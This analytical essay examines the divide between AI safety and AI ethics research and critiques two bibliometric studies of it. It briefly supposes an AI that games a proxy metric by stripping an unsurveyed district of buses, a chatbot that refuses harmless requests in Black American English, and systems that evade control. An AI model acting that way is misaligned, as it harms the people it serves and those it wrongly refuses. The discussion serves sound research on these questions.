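Safety researchers also accuse these critics of habitually assuming that AI is weaker than its makers claim. At the Truthdig event in 2023, Gebru told her audience not to "buy into this super intelligence hype". She argued that companies overstate what their systems can do so that people will use them, and cited OpenAI's program for detecting AI-written text, which the company quietly withdrew that year.

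The detector was poor. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, by OpenAI's own figures. If 10 students in a class of 100 had used AI, it would have caught two or three of them and wrongly flagged about eight of the others. But OpenAI published these figures when it released the program, so the example is better evidence of a bad product than of deception.

Generalising from such products was a mistake, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Underrating AI also weakens the critics' case, because some of the harms they care about, such as accurate surveillance of a minority, come from systems that work.

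One could attribute the critics' scepticism to the foundations that pay some of them to study present harms, and safety researchers' alarm to their funders' beliefs, but neither explanation would help anyone predict what an AI agent can do.

### What funding and ancestry can establish

Evidence on tobacco funding showed not only who had taken money but also how their conclusions differed. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. A similar comparison for AI could test whether company-funded fairness papers recommend technical fixes more often, or whether researchers with longtermist funders give higher estimates of catastrophic risk. It would need to account for the possibility that funders choose people who already agree with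 them.

Knowing who funds research helps explain which questions researchers ask more than which answers they reach. A company may be more willing to fund a study of how to equalise a product's error rates than one of whether it should sell the product. A foundation worried about extinction will likewise fund few studies of hospital software. Even if every resulting paper is correct, the literature as a whole could still give a distorted picture of what matters.

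How much a reader should discount a result depends on whether other people can check it. Chouldechova's identity can be proved with algebra, so it holds no matter who funded the work. The health-care algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the racial gap on its own data, although it would have preferred a different result. The claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction is much harder to check, and so is the claim that the danger is only hype, so it is reasonable to ask who pays the person making either claim and whose opinions they hear every day. Abdalla and Abdalla want all researchers to publish their complete funding history, which would make the question about pay easier to answer for both sides.

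## How separate the research communities are, and proposals to join them

People who share funders, forums and conferences tend to write papers together. Two recent studies used published papers to measure the gap between AI safety and AI ethics. Both teams found that it was wide and want to narrow it.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language technology, AI ethics and AI security, published from 2020 to 2025. They kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

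Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety (2,874 papers) or pure ethics (2,959) if all its keywords came from one list. The other 609 were mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers in the collection. For the author network, they dropped anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

In this network a tie joins any two people who have written a paper together. The main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join people from the same camp. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for ties involving safety researchers and 68.2% for ties involving ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because a tie between the camps lowers each camp's figure but counts only once in the total. For every such tie, the percentages imply about 2.77 ties within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and

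(2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

The sum comes out so exactly that everyone in it probably belonged to one of two camps. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) were mixed, meaning their papers contained keywords from both lists, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted these authors' ties. They can't have left them out, because then no tie would have crossed the divide. Anyone who has co-written a safety paper has a safety keyword on her record, so she can't be a pure ethics author. Most likely they assigned each mixed author to one side, in which case the 83.1% depends heavily on how they chose the side.

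The result is also partly circular. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share papers, so their labels will often match even if nobody prefers their own camp. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author has three papers and takes the majority label. Two people who wrote one of their three papers together will have the same label 62.5% of the time, and two who wrote two together will match 75% of the time. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling labels among authors, which removes this effect from the baseline. They should have shuffled the papers' labels and then recalculated the authors' labels.

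The keywords are imprecise too. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions either could count as mixed. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model filtered out irrelevant papers well, and its decisions matched those of two human annotators in 109 and 113 of 120 cases. But each paper's label still depended on keyword counts.

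A second network, which links papers that share an author, gives better evidence because each paper has its own keywords. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, compared with about 50% if papers were linked at random. Researchers tend to stay in one field, though less strictly than the headline figure suggests.

### Is the connection fragile?

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two camps depend on a few well-connected people to link them. They counted how many of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers passed through the authors with the most connections. They compared the result with two random versions of the network, one that kept the ties but shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and one that kept each author's number of ties but changed who they were tied to.

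| Share of chains passing through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share for the top 1%, about 46 people, was 58.0% in the real network and 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration would therefore exist whatever the researchers worked on, because a few people have far more co-authors than everyone else. Roytburg and Miller write that removing the best-connected authors makes the connection decay much faster than in the random networks. Their figures don't support this. The top 5%'s share fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties.

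In their data, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5% if labels didn't matter. The figure was 23.6% for safety–safety pairs but only 15.0% for ethics–ethics pairs, so an ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics. This looks more like one fairly close community next to a scattered one than two closed camps.

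### How often papers discuss the other field

Researchers can read and respond to each other's work without writing papers together. To look for this kind of exchange, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025. Because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they assembled 1,780 safety papers by adding papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to the collection from their earlier review.

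OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement measured how fully the paper discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high and lower scores as low, so the possible combinations give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
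|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation: trying to discredit the other field | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement: leaving the other field's arguments alone | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: setting both fields' concerns side by side | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging: working jointly while keeping disagreements in view | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

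Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores can't show whether it was deliberate. A paper about robots with noisy sensors counts as disengaged even though it has little reason to discuss colonialism. The figure also needs a comparison, such as the share of safety papers that discuss economics, because most papers in any field ignore neighboring fields.

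Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits Häggström's impression that ethicists did most of the attacking. The percentages represent 26 ethics papers and six safety papers. In one example, "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", Raji and colleagues argued that fears about loss of control assume more competence than many systems have. Safety researchers can answer that argument, and "radical confrontation" is a harsh name for it. Safety researchers who dismiss ethics may also do so on web forums, which the collection leaves out.

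The model's scoring is the least secure part of the study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring 272 papers themselves and calculating Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanation wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own score if it convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher values partly reflect how persuasive the model's explanations were, so the original values are a better guide to its accuracy.

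Only 100 of the 272 papers came from the disengaged group. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, up to about 3% of the remaining disengaged papers could be in the wrong mode. That would be roughly 100 papers, which is many compared with the 163 in the other three modes combined.

Papers in those three modes named discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42% to 50%, against 35%), but were less likely to offer fairness methods (18% to 25%, against 30%). These differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and they may arise because papers about the relation between two fields are mostly conceptual. None of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones addressed resistance to adversarial attacks, a standard safety topic that a fifth of disengaged papers covered. The fields did overlap on alignment, particularly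 on whose values a system should follow.

### Justice-oriented critics in the counts

Neither study can show where justice-oriented critics stand, because both put a paper that equalises false-positive rates and a paper that calls doing so pointless in the same ethics category. Roytburg and Miller's ethics keywords include "fairness metrics", "digital colonialism" and "copyright", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include every paper from two conferences.

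In the network, a paper co-written by a decolonial theorist and a statistician counts as a tie within one camp. The second study covers only confrontation with safety, so it would miss any attacks the two made on each other in print. Many critics also publish elsewhere. Benjamin's best-known work on the subject is a book, and "Decolonial AI" appeared in a philosophy journal.

Neither set of figures measures the distance between critics and fairness engineers, which Valença and de Souza Santos tried to measure by comparing definitions. A better study would have people read the papers and sort them into three groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their two-way division is a convenience and that there is little research on AI ethics as a community.

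Even three groups may be too few to describe people's views on AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists questions that divide people within each camp, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work and whether openly released models are dangerous. It also lists groups outside both camps, including open-source developers, security professionals and people who want AI development to go faster. For example, someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think that companies' power is the main danger.

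### Joint work on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between joining communities, worldviews and problems. They argue only for joining problems, and leave open whether joining communities or worldviews is feasible or even desirable.

Roytburg and Miller suggest, among other things, studying how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other. The forum's content filter, for example, protected some users from abuse by silencing others. They propose building such conflicts into a shared benchmark, in which a model would have to both resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its rules) and treat groups equally.

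Suppose version A of a chatbot refuses 97% of harmful requests, but also 14% of harmless ones in Black American English. Version B refuses 92% and 4% respectively. A would score better on a safety benchmark, and B on a fairness benchmark. A joint benchmark would show developers that A refuses five more of every hundred harmful requests than B, but also ten more of every hundred harmless ones in Black American English. It would not settle whether the trade-off is worthwhile, and critics would still ask who gets to decide.

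A mathematical result from safety research supports including more people in such decisions. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented the argument, which he had developed with Simon Zhuang, at a 2023 Stanford workshop for safety and ethics researchers (reconstructed in Valenzuela and Harding 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). If a system can measure only some of the things that matter to the person it serves, then under mild assumptions it will eventually make her worse off, because it takes resources from the things it doesn't measure to improve the ones it does.

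Hadfield-Menell then replaced the several things with several people. Suppose a city runs 100 hours of bus service a day, 25 in each of four districts, and lets an AI system adjust the timetable to raise passenger satisfaction. The satisfaction survey covers only three of the districts. Each hour of service that the system moves from the fourth district to the others improves its score, so it continues until the fourth district has no buses, and the residents left out of the survey are worse off than before.

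Members of the audience pointed out that real interests are seldom so independent. If nurses from the fourth district staff the hospital in the first, cutting their bus will eventually lower satisfaction in the first district too. The argument also requires less than justice-oriented critics want, because adding the fourth district to the survey would protect its buses somewhat but still give its residents no vote on the timetable.

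### Sociotechnical safety

A broader proposal is to change what safety research studies. In "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" (2023), an editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued against a narrowly technical approach. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises their argument as saying that researchers should place an AI system's risks in the context of the wider sociotechnical system, which includes the technology and the people, institutions and rules around it.

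A technical team would test whether operators can switch off the power-grid controller described earlier. A sociotechnical team would also find out whether anyone is on duty at night, and whether managers punish operators who cause a blackout by switching the controller off needlessly. Operators who fear punishment may not use the switch, even if it works perfectly.

Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* notes that safety engineers in other fields have long taken a sociotechnical approach, and Kroll and colleagues made the same point using aviation and nuclear power as examples. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which Nelson led, also took this approach to safety and counted discrimination among the harms to prevent, according to Tech Policy Press.

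The approach has attracted people from both fields. Researchers from the US government's AI standards centre and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, contributed to *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). The paper found considerable overlap in what people in the two fields want from AI. Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote "Decolonial AI", spoke at the Stanford workshop and asked safety researchers to consider the cheap labour behind AI systems. She wanted affected communities to share in decisions, but conceded that it was unclear whom to involve when so many people are shut out of power.

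Mike Solana, of the investment firm Founders Fund, thinks that widening the meaning of "safety" confuses unrelated problems. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he contrasts preventing human extinction with making an image generator draw more women in headscarves. These problems are different, but the contrast would be less striking if he had used a hospital algorithm that passes over sick patients instead of the image generator.

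A more serious difficulty is that the term "sociotechnical AI safety" is vague. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded it as a category because they could not tell what it means in practice or how it differs from other safety work. They also suspect that calls for it partly explain why safety papers so often place ethical concerns alongside safety concerns without combining the two. A laboratory could adopt the term, add a paragraph about society to each report, and otherwise change nothing. Asking who is on duty at the switch is useful because the answer could change the design.

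### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that people can cooperate on policy without settling these disagreements. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it to explain how judges with different philosophies can agree on the result in a particular case without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it.

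Safety researchers and justice-oriented critics could both support a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents, but for different reasons. The researchers might want early warning of systems that evade control, while the critics might want people who have suffered harm to be able to use the reports in court. Neither group would have to persuade the other about extinction or colonialism. In a summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stix and Maas write that past groups of experts owed much of their policy success to this kind of collaboration.

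The agreement may break down during drafting, when "serious" has to be defined. A definition as narrow as California's definition of catastrophic risk would satisfy only one side. The two sides would then have to discuss their reasons after all, or write a definition with two parts. A two-part definition often works, as the European Union's list of reportable incidents shows.

Stix and Maas's method works only when the same law can give both sides what they want. The proposal to trade American state laws for federal safety rules might not have met that condition. In such a case the method offers no help, except perhaps that people who have already cooperated on one law may hesitate to trade away their partners' interests in the next.

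### Present harms that build towards catastrophe

Kasirzadeh has proposed a deeper connection. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she observes that writers on extinction usually imagine a decisive event. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are catastrophic only in total. Kasirzadeh adds a second type, accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

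A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a society's ability to absorb shocks starts at 100 points, and the society collapses if the total falls below 50. A long blackout that removes 40 points would leave it at 60, and the society would survive. Now suppose that disinformation, surveillance and sudden job losses remove eight points a year, while courts, newspapers and welfare offices restore five. After four years the total is 88, and the same blackout would reduce it to 48, causing a collapse even though none of the smaller harms was a catastrophe.

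If this is right, someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to fund work on disinformation or surveillance, and the distraction argument is somewhat weaker. But the theory is quite uncertain, because the numbers above are invented and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. Societies also recover from harm, sometimes by creating institutions that leave them stronger, so the annual loss of three points could just as well be a gain. And because almost any harm could contribute a little, the theory gives funders little basis for choosing among them.

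Justice-oriented critics have a different reason to be wary. Accumulative risk gives present harms weight because of where they might lead. The patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over needed nurses whether or not passing them over weakened civilisation, and the harm to Sama's labellers also matters regardless of its wider effects. A funder who accepted only Kasirzadeh's argument might drop both cases on learning that they had no effect on the threshold. The argument is best used to give people who would otherwise ignore these harms an additional reason to prevent them.

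### The case for staying separate

Roytburg and Miller call the gap between the fields a schism. Emily Bender had objected to this word in a July 2023 essay, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism divides a group that was once united, and in her view AI ethics and AI safety were never united.

The history mostly supports her, since the two fields began with different concerns. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) names some older fields that both grew out of, including safety engineering and the ethics of technology, but these shared origins don't mean the two were ever one community.

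Bender's point does not rule out joint work, since people who have never worked together can start. But it does mean that an ethicist who declines to cooperate isn't breaking up an existing partnership and needs no special excuse for continuing her own research. Bristow and colleagues believe that only a minority reject bridging the communities, but they give no count. They also withheld their references to these critics, as they did with other sensitive sources, so readers cannot check what the critics argued.

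Some critics fear that joining the communities would let one absorb the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise the danger that people will invoke another field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. Their figures are consistent with this, since 40 per cent of safety papers mention ethics but most of those do no more than mention it.

Joint institutions can have the same effect. At the Stanford workshop, researchers from Google DeepMind described consulting panels drawn from marginalised groups. Audience members questioned whether the process was legitimate when a leading AI developer ran it and researchers wrote the final rules. When Britain's renamed institute dropped bias from its remit, any critics who had relied on it to test for discrimination would have had to start again elsewhere.

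Some people in AI ethics face more of this risk than others. A fairness researcher who measures error rates can join a safety team fairly easily, because both work with models, datasets and tests. A critic who thinks the company should not build the system would find it much harder to fit in. If safety researchers and fairness engineers merged and left such critics out, Roytburg and Miller's homophily figure would fall, so the divide would be closing by their measure.

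Separate research also catches more mistakes. Suppose two reviewers examine the same system and each overlooks 30% of its faults. If their oversights are independent, both will miss only 9% of the faults. If they trained together and their oversights have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss

0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%,

which is more than twice as many. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a similar case in words when they warn that a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry.

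Separate research communities can catch faults that a single one would miss, but only if somebody reads the work of both. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Researchers in the two fields could read and cite each other's results without sharing a department, conference or funder.
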